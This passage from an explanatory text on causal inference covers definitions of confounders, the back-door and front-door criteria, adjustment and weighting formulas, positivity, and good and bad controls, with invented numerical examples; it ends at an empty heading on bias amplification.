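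One reason analysts relied on association and changed estimates for so long may be that these are the only two of the six that data can confirm. For measured variables, an analyst can look for the association or the change. Confirming any of the other four requires knowing the diagram or the true effect. Data alone still can't rule out an association or a changed estimate, because the set S that would reveal the association might include an unmeasured variable.

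### Membership of some minimal set

That leaves the fourth definition. It meets the requirement of usefulness automatically: take Z out of a minimal sufficient set to which it belongs, and what is left is no longer sufficient. (In cases like the one with the cancelling risks, putting Z back may not improve the estimated difference, but it does remove the confounding.)

Adjusting for every variable that belongs to a minimal sufficient set removes the confounding. This is not obvious, because adding variables to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. In the M-graph, for example, the empty set is sufficient but Z alone is not. VanderWeele and Shpitser proved that the union of all the minimal sufficient sets is always sufficient. Their proof starts from the fact that every member of a minimal sufficient set is an ancestor of X or of Y. Z is an ancestor of neither, so it does not belong to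 any minimal sufficient set.

The parents of X form a sufficient set, and the proof starts with a minimal sufficient subset of them. The next step is to add other ancestors of X or Y that X doesn't affect. An added variable can make the set insufficient only by opening a path at a collider. But since the added variable is an ancestor of X or Y, so is the collider. Following the arrows from the collider to X or Y, instead of the original path, gives a back-door path that was open before the addition, which is impossible because the starting set was sufficient.

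The fourth definition isn't the only one that could meet both requirements. VanderWeele and Shpitser point out that one could also define a confounder as a variable that turns some insufficient set into a sufficient one. On a causal diagram, this definition would also guarantee that adjusting for all confounders removes confounding. But it would make U₁ a confounder in the M-graph, where X and Y aren't confounded to begin with, because adjusting for Z introduces bias that also adjusting for U₁ removes. They prefer to say that U₁ is a confounder conditional on Z. Similarly, on the diagram X ← Z₁ ← Z₂ → Y, Z₁ and Z₂ are both confounders, but neither is a confounder conditional on the other.

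This conditional version is more useful for deciding what to measure next. The unconditional label has odd consequences. For example, if adjusting for height and weight together removes the confounding, and adjusting for body mass index alone also does, then all three are confounders, although nobody needs to adjust for all three.

### Surrogate confounders

VanderWeele and Shpitser propose the term "surrogate confounder" for a variable that reduces bias when adjusted for but doesn't belong to any minimal sufficient set. The typical case is a proxy, which tracks a confounder without affecting X or Y itself.

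Suppose the school in the earlier example never tested what its students knew. Instead, a teacher guessed, and was right about 80% of those who knew the material and 80% of those who didn't. The guess had no influence on who took the course or who passed. The true effect of the course was 0.20, and the raw comparison gave 0.50. Adjusting for the teacher's guess gives 0.42, which removes about a quarter of the bias. If the teacher were right 95% of the time, the adjusted estimate would be 0.28.

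Can an analyst count on a proxy to help? Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, give conditions under which it does for a treatment that people either receive or don't. Three things must hold:

- The proxy depends only on the unmeasured confounder U, so that given U it carries no information about X or Y.
- As U rises, the probability of treatment never changes direction. Neither does the average outcome, which must also move the same way among the treated and the untreated.
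- The proxy and U go up together in a fairly strong sense. It is enough, for example, that the proxy equals U plus independent Gaussian noise, or that it sorts U into ordered bands.

The adjusted estimate then lies between the raw estimate and the true value. This result applies to ages recorded only in ranges and to figures like those of the 2020 US Census, to which the Census Bureau added noise to protect privacy. It doesn't apply to confounders with three or more unordered categories.

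The conditions also explain the rapid test. The test influenced the prescription directly, so it wasn't a pure proxy for the type of infection. Having a bacterial infection also raised the chance of recovery among treated patients but lowered it among untreated ones, which breaks the second condition. Zhang and Lee found a similar pattern in published cases where splitting a continuous confounder in two failed to reduce the bias. In every case, the treatment probability or the average outcome changed direction. The conditions are partly testable. If they hold with all the relationships increasing, then the treatment rate and the average outcome in each treatment group must never fall as the proxy rises.

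Whether a variable is a confounder or only a surrogate for one can depend on what the diagram includes. VanderWeele and Shpitser consider a confounder measured with error. If the diagram includes the error as a separate variable, the measured value and the error together determine the true value, so they form a minimal sufficient set and both count as confounders. If the diagram omits the error, the measured value is only a surrogate. The difference in classification doesn't matter in practice, because an analyst never has data on the error.

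### The active-path definition

Machine-learning researchers need a definition that also works for prediction, where there may be no treatment at all. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*, uses one based on Pearl's work. Z is a confounder of the relationship between X and Y if

- there is an active path from Z to X that doesn't go through Y, and
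- there is an active path from Z to Y that doesn't go through X.

The definition treats X and Y alike, so it suits anticausal prediction tasks, in which the label causes the features, as when Parkinson's disease changes how people walk. For a model with many input features, Chaibub Neto requires that the path from Z to the label not pass through any of them, and that active paths also connect Z to features without passing through the label.

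Taken literally, the definition gives the following results when the analyst hasn't conditioned on anything.

| Role of Z | Diagram | Path to X avoiding Y | Path to Y avoiding X | Confounder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | X ← Z → Y | Z → X | Z → Y | Yes |
| Instrument | Z → X → Y, X ← U → Y | Z → X | None | No |
| Proxy | X ← U → Y, U → Z | Z ← U → X | Z ← U → Y | Yes |
| Mediator | X → Z → Y | Z ← X | Z → Y | Yes |
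| Common effect | X → Z ← Y | Z ← X | Z ← Y | Yes |
| Middle of the M-graph | X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y | Z ← U₁ → X | Z ← U₂ → Y | Yes |

An instrument Z is a variable that affects X and has no connection with Y except through X, such as the distance to a clinic that offers a treatment. The active-path definition rightly excludes Z as a confounder, but the traditional definition wrongly includes it whenever X and Y have a hidden common cause U. X is then a collider on the path Z → X ← U → Y, so Z and Y are associated among people with the same X.

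But the definition accepts the other five, and only the common cause is generally safe to adjust for. Adjusting for the mediator removes part of the effect the analyst wants to estimate, and adjusting for the common effect or the middle variable of the M-graph creates an association. The definition needs more conditions to serve as a rule for adjustment.

Z must not be an effect of X, which rules out the mediator and the common effect. In an anticausal task, where Y is the cause, Z must not be an effect of Y. Z must also lie on a back-door path that is open before any adjustment. This excludes the middle variable of the M-graph, where the only path between X and Y has a collider at Z. It also excludes the proxy, though an analyst can still use it as a surrogate if Zhang and Lee's conditions seem plausible. The ban on effects of X is still needed because a mediator can also lie on an open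 back-door path. For example, if U causes both X and the mediator Z, then Z is on the path X ← U → Z → Y.

The rapid test satisfies both conditions, but adjusting for it alone still made the estimate worse. The last condition therefore has to apply to the whole set of variables, which together must block every back-door path.

Chaibub Neto doesn't apply the definition as literally as in the table. In his companion paper, *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (2020), the analyst lists mediators separately from confounders. In a linear model, the correlation between label and feature is then the sum of the label's direct effect, its effect through the mediators, and a spurious contribution from the confounders. The mediated term is a real effect of the label, and whether to keep it depends on what the model is for. The separate list partly makes up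 for the conditions missing from the definition, but it comes from the analyst's knowledge of the subject rather than from the definition.

### Confounders created by selection

Data collection can also make a variable meet the active-path definition. Chaibub Neto gives a diagram in which Z affects the feature X but not the label Y, while both Z and Y affect whether a person enters the dataset. Selection, S, is then a collider on the path X ← Z → S ← Y. The dataset includes only selected people, which opens this path, so Z has an active path to Y that avoids X.

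Chaibub Neto and colleagues point out that younger people are more likely to enrol in smartphone studies of Parkinson's disease because they tend to be more comfortable with the technology, and that patients are more motivated to enrol than healthy people. A hypothetical example can separate the effect of selection from the effect of age on the disease itself. In this example, a disease affects 10% of both young and old people, and a study recruits from 1,000 people in each age group. Of the patients, 20% enrol whatever their age, along with 10% of healthy young people and 2% of healthy old people.

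| | Patients enrolled | Healthy people enrolled | Share of enrolled people with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| Old | 20 | 18 | 53% |

In the dataset, old people are almost three times as likely as young people to have the disease. If age also affects how people walk, a model that predicts the disease from walking can gain accuracy by detecting age. But if old age had reduced enrolment by the same factor among patients and healthy people, age and disease would have remained independent in the dataset despite the active path.

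Under the definitions that VanderWeele and Shpitser compare, age wouldn't be a confounder in this example. The disease is now the cause, and the path from it to walking starts with an arrow from the disease to enrolment, so it isn't a back-door path. An epidemiologist would more likely call the problem selection bias. The name matters little for a predictive model, because the spurious association enters the training data either way, and comparing people of the same age blocks the path. The active-path definition suits prediction better, provided the analyst adds the conditions that exclude mediators and colliders.

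### Confounding paths and arcs

Guo and Zhao (2023) argue in *Confounder selection via iterative graph expansion* that confounders are hard to define because a set of variables can remove confounding while a larger set that contains it doesn't. They also object that VanderWeele and Shpitser's preferred definition doesn't give analysts a practical way to choose variables. This criticism is fair because an analyst has to find a minimal sufficient set before knowing whether a variable belongs to one, and by then no longer needs to know which variables count as confounders.

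Guo and Zhao define the paths that cause confounding rather than the variables that cause it. A confounding path between two variables is a path with an arrowhead pointing at each of them. A confounding arc is a confounding path with no colliders. For example, X ← Z → Y is a confounding arc, but X → Z → Y isn't a confounding path because no arrowhead points at X. Every confounding path is either a single arc or several arcs joined at colliders. The confounding path in the M-graph consists of the arcs X ← U₁ → Z and Z ← U₂ → Y. No single arc runs between X and Y, so they aren't confounded until someone adjusts for Z.

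If a set of variables blocks an arc, adding more variables to the set cannot unblock it, because an arc has no collider for them to open. Adding variables can open a confounding path only if the path consists of two or more arcs.

In these terms, a set is sufficient if it contains no descendants of X or Y and blocks every confounding path between them. Guo and Zhao prove that this is equivalent to the back-door criterion whenever X affects Y. The back-door criterion also covers paths that have an arrow into X but leave Y by an outward arrow. Each of these paths must contain a collider, where two arrows meet head to head, because otherwise Y would cause X and the diagram would contain a loop. The collider nearest Y along the path is a descendant of Y, so any set without descendants of Y already blocks the path. The new version treats X and Y symmetrically, so it applies equally well when the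 label causes the features.

The "butterfly" diagram shows why it helps to think in arcs instead of classifying variables as good or bad to adjust for. It adds the arrows Z → X and Z → Y to the M-graph, so Z is a common cause of X and Y as well as a collider. There are now three arcs between X and Y: X ← Z → Y, X ← U₁ → Z → Y and X ← Z ← U₂ → Y. Adjusting for Z blocks all three but opens the longer path X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y. This path consists of two arcs that meet at Z. Adjusting for U₁ or U₂ as well blocks one of them, which closes the path without reopening any of the first three arcs. Z is therefore not sufficient by itself, but both minimal sufficient sets, {Z, U₁} and {Z, U₂}, contain it.

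## The back-door criterion and the adjustment formula

Both of the sets that work in the butterfly diagram, {Z, U₁} and {Z, U₂}, satisfy the back-door criterion, which Pearl introduced in 1993. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion for the effect of X on Y if

- it contains no descendants of X, and
- its members together block all the back-door paths from X to Y.

If Z passes, the adjustment formula from the school example gives the effect of setting X:

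P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x,z)P(z), summed over z

Here z runs over every combination of values of the variables in Z.

### Why there are two conditions

Without the blocking condition, the empty set would always satisfy the criterion, even though adjusting for nothing leaves all the confounding in place. In the school example, the unadjusted estimate was 0.50, while the true effect was 0.20.

The ban on descendants is harder to motivate. A reader complained to Pearl that it seemed to have been added only because the criterion fails without it. Pearl replied in *Back-door criterion and epidemiology* (2007) by deriving the ban from three aims. An adjustment should block all spurious paths, leave the directed paths from X to Y undisturbed, and create no new spurious paths. Adjusting for a mediator violates the second aim because it blocks a path that carries part of the effect.

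Variables further downstream can violate the third. Suppose the school assigns its revision course by coin flip, so there are no back-door paths. As before, 55% of students pass with the course and 35% without it. Later, 80% of those who passed and 20% of those who failed sign up for an advanced class. An analyst who adjusts for signing up will estimate the effect of the course at 0.13 instead of 0.20.

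The path responsible runs through a disturbance that diagrams usually omit. Whether a student passes depends on the course and on other things, such as luck on the day. If we add luck to the diagram, the exam result becomes a collider (course → result ← luck). Signing up for the advanced class is an effect of the result, so conditioning on signing up partly opens this path. Among the students who signed up, those who had taken the course needed less luck on the exam.

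Adjusting for some descendants of X introduces no bias. Suppose the school sends a newsletter to a random 90% of the students who take the course and a random 10% of the others. If the newsletter has no effects of its own, adjusting for it is harmless. The back-door criterion still excludes it, so meeting the criterion is sufficient but not necessary for the adjustment formula to hold. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins, in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012), gave a more permissive criterion that is both necessary and sufficient.

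### A diagram with six covariates

Pearl's illustration has six variables besides X and Y. The arrows are X₁ → X₃, X₁ → X₄, X₂ → X₄, X₂ → X₅, X₃ → X, X₄ → X, X₄ → Y, X₅ → Y, X → X₆ and X₆ → Y. This is the butterfly diagram with X₄ in the middle, plus an extra variable on each outer wing (X₃ and X₅) and a mediator (X₆) between X and Y.

The ban on descendants rules out X₆. There are four back-door paths to block:

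| Back-door path | Adjusting for X₄ | Adjusting for X₃ and X₄ | Adjusting for X₄ and X₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ← X₄ → Y | blocked at X₄ | blocked at X₄ | blocked at X₄ |
| X ← X₃ ← X₁ → X₄ → Y | blocked at X₄ | blocked at X₃ and X₄ | blocked at X₄ |
| X ← X₄ ← X₂ → X₅ → Y | blocked at X₄ | blocked at X₄ | blocked at X₄ and X₅ |
| X ← X₃ ← X₁ → X₄ ← X₂ → X₅ → Y | active | blocked at X₃ | blocked at X₅ |

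Adjusting for X₄ alone is not enough, even though it is a direct cause of both X and Y. As in the butterfly diagram, this adjustment blocks the first three paths but opens the last one, on which X₄ is a collider.

In a made-up example, X is a blood-pressure pill, Y is a stroke, and X₄ is blood pressure before treatment. A stressful job (X₁) raises blood pressure and also comes with a health plan (X₃) that pays for the pill. A gene (X₂) also raises blood pressure, and it stiffens the arteries (X₅), which leads to strokes. Among people with the same blood pressure before treatment, those who take the pill are more likely to have the health plan, and therefore the stressful job. Because the job helps explain their blood pressure, they are less likely to have the gene. They therefore have fewer strokes for a reason unrelated to the pill, which makes the pill look more effective than it is.

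Adjusting for the health plan as well blocks the path near X, and adjusting for the state of the arteries blocks it near Y. Either is enough, as is adjusting for X₁ or X₂ along with X₄. Every sufficient set must include X₄, because it is the only variable between X and Y on the path X ← X₄ → Y. Pearl (2009) adds in *Causal inference in statistics* that X₄ can still be uncorrelated with both X and Y if the associations along different paths cancel. An analyst who screened variables by correlation would then discard X₄, the only variable that every sufficient set needs.

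### Deriving the formula

The proof starts from the truncated factorisation, in which setting X to x divides the joint distribution by P(x|t). Here t stands for the values of T, the parents of X. Summing over all the variables except Y gives a formula that adjusts for the parents:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x,t)P(t), summed over t

This is already an adjustment formula, but it cannot be used if some of the parents are unmeasured, as with last year's eelworms. The remaining steps replace T with Z. *A proof for the back-door criterion* (2024) sets them out, following Pearl's book *Causality*.

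1. Split each term according to the value of Z. This is ordinary probability and needs no assumptions: P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x,z,t)P(z|x,t)P(t), summed over z and t.
2. Replace P(z|x,t) with P(z|t). Given its parents, X carries no information about variables it doesn't affect, and the criterion bans descendants of X from Z.
3. Replace P(y|x,z,t) with P(y|x,z). If the parents still carried information about Y given X and Z, there would have to be an open path from X back through its causes to Y, and Z blocks all such paths.
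4. Sum over t. The only factors that still contain t are P(z|t)P(t), and they add up to P(z).

The expression reduces to Σ P(y|x,z)P(z). The parents of X have dropped out, so they don't all have to be measured. In the six-covariate diagram, for example, the parents of X are X₃ and X₄, but an analyst who has no data on X₃ can adjust for X₄ and X₅ instead.

Pearl (2015), in *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, gives a shorter version that makes it easier to see where a forbidden variable does its damage. By the rules of probability,

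P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x),z)P(z|do(x)), summed over z

Blocking the back-door paths allows us to replace P(y|do(x),z) with P(y|x,z). Replacing P(z|do(x)) with P(z) is valid only if setting X does not change the distribution of Z. When Z is whether a student signs up for the advanced class, only the first replacement is correct. The course raises the share of students who sign up from 41% to 53%, but the formula uses the overall share, 47%, in both cases. Using 53% gives the correct value of 0.55 with the course, and using 41% gives the correct value of 0.35 without it.

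### The same result from ignorability

Statisticians who work with potential outcomes reach the same formula without a diagram. They assume ignorability given Z, so that X is independent of Y(x) among people with the same z. Then

P(Y(x)=y) = Σ P(Y(x)=y|z)P(z) = Σ P(Y(x)=y|x,z)P(z) = Σ P(y|x,z)P(z)

Ignorability justifies the second equals sign. The third relies on consistency, which means that for a person whose X was x, the potential outcome Y(x) is the outcome that occurred.

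Ignorability holds given any set that satisfies the back-door criterion. If a set contains no descendants of X but leaves a back-door path open, ignorability may still hold by coincidence in one population, but the diagram doesn't guarantee it, because it is also compatible with populations in which ignorability fails. With that qualification, the two conditions are equivalent, as Pearl's 1995 paper describes them.

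Under ignorability, the difference in outcomes between people with X = 1 and people with X = 0 within a stratum, where everyone has the same z, is the effect of X on the people in that stratum. This interpretation fails if X affects Z. In Pearl's example, education improves skill, and skill alone determines salary. Among people who have reached the same skill level, those with more schooling earn no more than the others. But many people in this group would have earned more with more schooling, because they would have become more skilled and left the stratum.

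### Standardisation and inverse weighting

Computing the adjustment formula takes two steps. The first is to predict the outcome in each stratum for people with X = x, and the second is to average these predictions, weighting each stratum by its share of the whole population. Epidemiologists and demographers call this standardisation.

Miguel Hernán and James Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example with 20 heart patients, each of whom stands for a billion identical people so that chance plays no part. X is a heart transplant, Y is death and Z is whether the patient was in critical condition beforehand. Of the 13 patients with a transplant, 7 died, compared with 3 of the 7 without one, so the risk ratio is 1.26 and transplants look harmful. But with or without a transplant, the risk of death was 1/4 for non-critical patients and 2/3 for critical ones. Weighting these risks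 by each group's share of the population, 40% non-critical and 60% critical, gives a standardised risk of 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.5 both with and without a transplant, so the standardised risk ratio is 1.

As in the school example, the weights are P(z) because the question is about the whole population. Among the patients who had a transplant, 9 of 13 were critical. Weighting by those proportions, P(z|x), gives 4/13 × 1/4 + 9/13 × 2/3 = 7/13, which is the raw risk we started with, because weighting by P(z|x) always undoes the stratification.

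Inverse probability weighting reaches the same answer by another route. Since P(x,y,z) = P(y|x,z)P(x|z)P(z), each term of the adjustment formula can also take the form

P(y|x,z)P(z) = P(x,y,z) / P(x|z)

In practice, this means counting each patient 1/P(x|z) times, where P(x|z) is the probability that a patient in the same condition z gets the same treatment x. For example, three of the 12 critical patients had no transplant, so P(x|z) is 1/4 for each of them and each counts four times.

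| Group | Patients | Deaths | P(x\|z) | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant, not critical | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Transplant, critical | 9 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 12 | 8 |
| No transplant, not critical | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| No transplant, critical | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

The weighted population has 40 members, as if every patient had been observed both with and without a transplant. Condition no longer predicts treatment, so a raw comparison is fair. It shows 10 deaths out of 20 in each group.

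Standardisation needs a model of the outcome, P(y|x,z), and weighting needs a model of the treatment, P(x|z). The two methods give the same result when these probabilities are exact. This simple form of weighting does not work for a continuous treatment, such as a dose, and must be generalised.

The probability of receiving the treatment given Z is the propensity score, and analysts often match or weight people by it. Pearl warns that propensity scores are only an efficient way to estimate the right-hand side of the adjustment formula, which is the wrong quantity if Z fails the back-door criterion. For instance, weighting the pill-takers by a propensity score based on blood pressure alone would not remove the bias from the open path.

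### Every stratum needs every treatment

Both computations assume positivity, which means that P(x|z) is greater than zero for every z that occurs in the population and every x the analyst wants to compare. If doctors had given transplants to all 12 critical patients, P(y|x,z) would be undefined for critical patients without a transplant, because the data would contain none.

Standardisation fails visibly here because one of its inputs is missing, whereas weighting still returns a number. If the risks of death stay at 1/4 and 2/3, the weighted risk with a transplant is 0.5, as before. The only patients without a transplant are the four non-critical ones, who count double and contribute 2 deaths. Dividing by the population of 20, as the usual formula does, gives a risk of 0.1. Transplants now appear to multiply the risk of death by five, although they make no difference to anyone. Hernán and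 Robins explain that such a comparison has no causal meaning because the two risks are for different groups of people.

Analysts can sometimes check positivity, unlike ignorability, by looking for empty cells in the data. Positivity needs to hold only for the variables they adjust for. If eye colour has no bearing on treatment or survival, they don't need to adjust for it, so it doesn't matter whether any blue-eyed patients went without a transplant.

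Adding variables to Z makes the positivity requirement harder to meet. Twenty yes-or-no variables define more than a million strata, and few datasets have both treated and untreated people in all of them. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that, M-bias aside, more covariates usually make ignorability more plausible but also make the treatment more predictable, which pushes P(x|z) towards 0 or 1.

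Many estimation methods need a stricter version of positivity, in which P(x|z) stays between fixed limits such as 0.05 and 0.95. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) found that this requirement is much stronger than it looks. In several of the cases it analysed, the difference between the treated and untreated groups' covariate means, averaged over all the covariates, must shrink towards zero as the number of covariates grows. The groups must therefore be nearly balanced on most covariates before any adjustment, which is a strong assumption when people chose their own treatment.

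### What the criterion takes for granted

The criterion tests a set of variables against a diagram, so its answer depends on the diagram being right. Guo and Zhao write that before applying it, an analyst has to think of all the relevant variables, measured or not, decide how they all affect one another, understand how a diagram expresses such assumptions, and draw it. They consider this a formidable task in practice. In his 1995 paper, Pearl concedes that observational data usually can't test the diagram's assumptions, and he sets sampling error aside by treating the sample as unlimited.

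The transplant data show how much the adjusted estimate depends on those assumptions. Suppose that among equally ill patients, doctors prefer to give hearts to non-smokers, and that nobody recorded who smoked. The untreated patients then include a larger share of smokers, who were more likely to die anyway. The adjusted risk ratio is still 1, and nothing in the records would reveal that it is biased. The true ratio must be above 1, because the transplant patients did no better despite their advantage.

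If the analyst knows about such a common cause but has no data on it, they will at least find that no measured set satisfies the back-door criterion. In the simplest case, where X affects Y directly and an unmeasured U affects both, no other method can recover the effect from data on X and Y without further assumptions, because any part of the association could be due to U. But in some diagrams the effect can still be computed even though no measured set satisfies the criterion.

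### The front-door criterion

Pearl's best-known example of this concerns smoking (X) and lung cancer (Y). Suppose an unmeasured gene (U) causes both cancer and a craving for nicotine. No one can adjust for the gene, so the back-door path X ← U → Y stays open. Suppose also that smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs (Z), and that the gene affects tar only through smoking. The diagram is then X → Z → Y, with arrows from U to X and Y.

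The analyst can estimate each link of the chain separately. For the effect of smoking on tar, no adjustment is necessary, because the path X ← U → Y ← Z is blocked at Y. For the effect of tar on cancer, there is a single back-door path, Z ← X ← U → Y, and adjusting for smoking blocks it. Combining the two gives the front-door formula:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(z|x) [Σ P(y|x′,z)P(x′)]

The inner sum, over x′, is the adjustment formula for the effect of tar, with smoking as the covariate. The outer sum, over z, weights the result by the amount of tar that smoking produces.

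An example with invented figures, including cancer rates far higher than real ones, shows how it works. In this example, half the population smokes, and 90% of smokers have tar deposits, compared with 10% of non-smokers.

| | Cancer rate with tar | Cancer rate without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 62% | 42% |
| Non-smokers | 38% | 18% |

Overall, 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer, a difference of 40 points. Averaging each column over smokers and non-smokers gives a cancer rate of 50% with tar and 30% without it, so tar adds 20 points. Smoking raises the share of people with tar by 80 points, so it raises the cancer rate by 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. The other 24 points come from the gene, which the analyst never observed.

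In general, Z satisfies the front-door criterion if it intercepts every directed path from X to Y, if no back-door path from X to Z is open, and if X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y. These conditions are demanding. For example, if smoking also damaged the lungs in some way that didn't involve tar, the formula would miss that part of the effect. The calculation also requires positivity, which here means that there must be some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it.

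Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, proved that the front-door formula holds only if Z intercepts every directed path from X to Y. They also found diagrams in which it holds although one or both of the criterion's other two conditions fail. They proved that a weaker pair of conditions is sufficient: no back-door path from X to Z is open, and no path from X to Y that starts with an arrow out of X is open once Z is held fixed. Nobody has yet found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for this formula, though Shpitser and his colleagues found them for ordinary adjustment.

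The front-door formula uses a variable that X affects, such as tar when X is smoking. Statisticians had long advised against adjusting for such variables, and the back-door criterion excludes them. The front-door formula is consistent with this rule because it doesn't put tar into the ordinary adjustment formula, where adjusting for tar would block the only path through which smoking affects the outcome.

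The fumigation study also needs a calculation in several stages. Last year's eelworms influenced both the farmers' choices and the number of birds and other predators, which influenced how many eelworms were left at the end of the season. The only measured variable that fumigation doesn't affect is the eelworm count before treatment, and it isn't on that path, so no measured set satisfies the back-door criterion. Pearl nevertheless derived a formula for the total effect of fumigation on yield from the three eelworm counts, the treatment and the yield. The effect could not be estimated if an unmeasured factor, such as the weather, influenced both the yield and the number of eelworms at the end of the season.

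## Which variables to adjust for and which to leave out

The back-door criterion excludes every descendant of X, even harmless ones such as the school's newsletter, so some sets of variables fail the criterion but still make the adjustment formula correct.

This strictness matters when an analyst doesn't know the order of events. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* gives the example of a drug (X), an outcome soon afterwards (Y) and long-term alcohol abuse (Z). If the drinking came first, it influences both X and Y, so the analyst must adjust for it. If it came after the drug, it has had no time to damage the liver and change the outcome, so adjusting for it is unnecessary but harmless. Adjusting is correct either way, but the back-door criterion permits it only if the drinking came first.

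### The complete adjustment criterion

Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins replaced the ban on descendants of X with a narrower one. The forbidden variables are those on a directed path from X to Y, apart from X itself, and all the descendants of those variables. They include mediators, effects of mediators, Y, and effects of Y. A set satisfies the adjustment criterion if

- it contains no forbidden variables, and
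- it blocks every path between X and Y except the directed paths from X to Y.

The second condition also covers paths that start with an arrow out of X and contain a collider, such as X → Z ← U → Y. A set without descendants of X always blocks these paths. If the set contains descendants of X, the analyst has to check that the paths are still blocked.

The reason not to adjust for a mediator's effects is less obvious than the reason not to adjust for the mediator itself. Suppose X → M → Y, and M also affects A. In *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes*, Perković, Textor and colleagues (2016) explain the problem with adjusting for A using a walk, which can visit the same variable twice. In the walk X → M → A ← M → Y, two arrowheads meet at A, so conditioning on A opens the walk, which isn't a causal route from X to Y.

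The criterion is complete, meaning that if a set fails it, the adjustment formula gives the wrong answer in at least one structural causal model with the same diagram. Shpitser and colleagues also proved that removing all descendants of X from a valid set leaves a set that satisfies the back-door criterion. An analyst who uses only the back-door criterion therefore has fewer sets to choose from, but can still recover every effect that adjustment can recover.

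That holds for data on the whole population, but in selected data it can become useful to adjust for a harmless descendant of X. Suppose the school has exam results only for students who answered a survey. The newsletter reminded students to answer, and conscientious students were more likely both to answer and to pass. Answering is a collider on the path course → newsletter → answering ← conscientiousness → result, so the selection opens this path. Adjusting for the newsletter blocks it again.

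Often the analyst doesn't know the direction of every arrow, since different diagrams can imply the same independences. *A Complete Generalized Adjustment Criterion* (Perković, Textor and colleagues, 2015) extends the criterion to graphs that represent a class of diagrams, with some arrows undirected or with possible hidden common causes. An adjustment set must be valid in every diagram of the class, so the forbidden variables include anything that might be a descendant of a possible mediator. A further condition, amenability, requires every possibly causal path from X to Y to start with an arrow that definitely points out of X and that no hidden common cause could explain.

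For example, suppose X affects Y and the only other connection between them is X ← A — B → Y, where the data can't show whether A causes B or B causes A. Adjusting for either A or B blocks the path in both cases. Now suppose the direction between X and A is also unknown. A might be a mediator, which the analyst must not adjust for, or it might lie on a back-door path, which the analyst must block. No adjustment set is valid in both cases. Data on another cause of X, unrelated to A, could reveal the direction between X and A. If A also causes X, then X is a collider between A and the other cause, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the data.

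### Good, neutral and bad controls

Economists call a variable a bad control if adding it to a regression moves the coefficient of X away from the effect they want to estimate. Under a well-known textbook rule from the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, a variable is a good control if its value was already fixed when X was determined, and a bad control if X could have affected it. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, use 18 small diagrams to show that some variables fixed before X are bad controls and that some variables X could have affected are not. The table groups most of their cases. X affects Y in all of them, either directly or through a mediator M.

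| Candidate Z | Relevant arrows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause of X and Y | X ← Z → Y | Good |
| Stand-in for a hidden common cause | X ← Z ← U → Y, or X ← U → Z → Y | Good |
| Common cause of X and a mediator | X ← Z → M → Y | Good |
| Cause of Y only | Z → Y | Neutral, helps precision |
| Cause of a mediator only | Z → M → Y | Neutral, helps precision |
| Cause of X only | Z → X | Neutral, hurts precision |
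| Cause of X only, with hidden confounding | Z → X ← U → Y | Bad |
| Effect of X only | X → Z | Neutral, hurts precision |
| Middle of the M-graph | X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y | Bad |
| Mediator | X → Z → Y | Bad |
| Effect of a mediator | X → M → Y, M → Z | Bad |
| Common effect of X and a cause of Y | X → Z ← U → Y | Bad |
| Effect of Y | Y → Z | Bad |

A stand-in lies on the back-door path itself, so adjusting for it removes all the confounding even though nobody has measured U. This makes it better than a proxy such as the teacher's guess in the earlier example, which was only an effect of the confounder, so adjusting for it removed only part of the bias.

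For the bad controls, some algebra shows how large the damage can be. If the model is linear and every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, the regression coefficient of X after adjusting for Z is

[ρ(X,Y) − ρ(X,Z)ρ(Y,Z)] / [1 − ρ(X,Z)²]

Adjusting for an effect of a mediator can bias the estimated effect of X on Y. In one example, X affects Y only through the mediator M, and M also affects Z. The standardized coefficients are 0.6 for X → M, 0.5 for M → Y and 0.8 for M → Z, so the true effect of X on Y is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. By Wright's rule, the correlation is 0.48 between X and Z and 0.40 between Y and Z. Adjusting for Z gives X a coefficient of (0.30 − 0.48 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.48²) ≈ 0.14, less than half the true effect. Adjusting for M itself would reduce the coefficient to 0.

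Adjusting for a mediator is right when the analyst wants to exclude the part of the effect that goes through it, unless a hidden variable affects both the mediator and Y. In that case the mediator is also a collider, and adjusting for it creates a new bias.

The birth-weight paradox may be an example of bias from a common effect. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the relationship reverses. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do birth defects and malnutrition, which also raise mortality. A small baby whose mother didn't smoke is therefore more likely to have one of these more dangerous conditions than a small baby whose mother did. Cinelli and colleagues give this as a plausible explanation for the reversal, which would mean that smoking doesn't protect small babies.

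Their example of conditioning on an effect of Y comes from economic history. During the nineteenth century, the average height of men in Britain and the United States fell, even though the economy and childhood nutrition improved. One possible reason is that some of the measurements come from soldiers. Taller men may have been less likely to enlist because they had better opportunities in civilian life. If so, a researcher who studies only soldiers conditions on an effect of height.

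When Z is an effect of Y, an analyst who adjusts for Z can still test whether the effect of X on Y is zero, but cannot estimate its size. The test works because X and Y remain independent after the adjustment if X has no effect on Y and nothing else connects X to Z.

### Bias amplification

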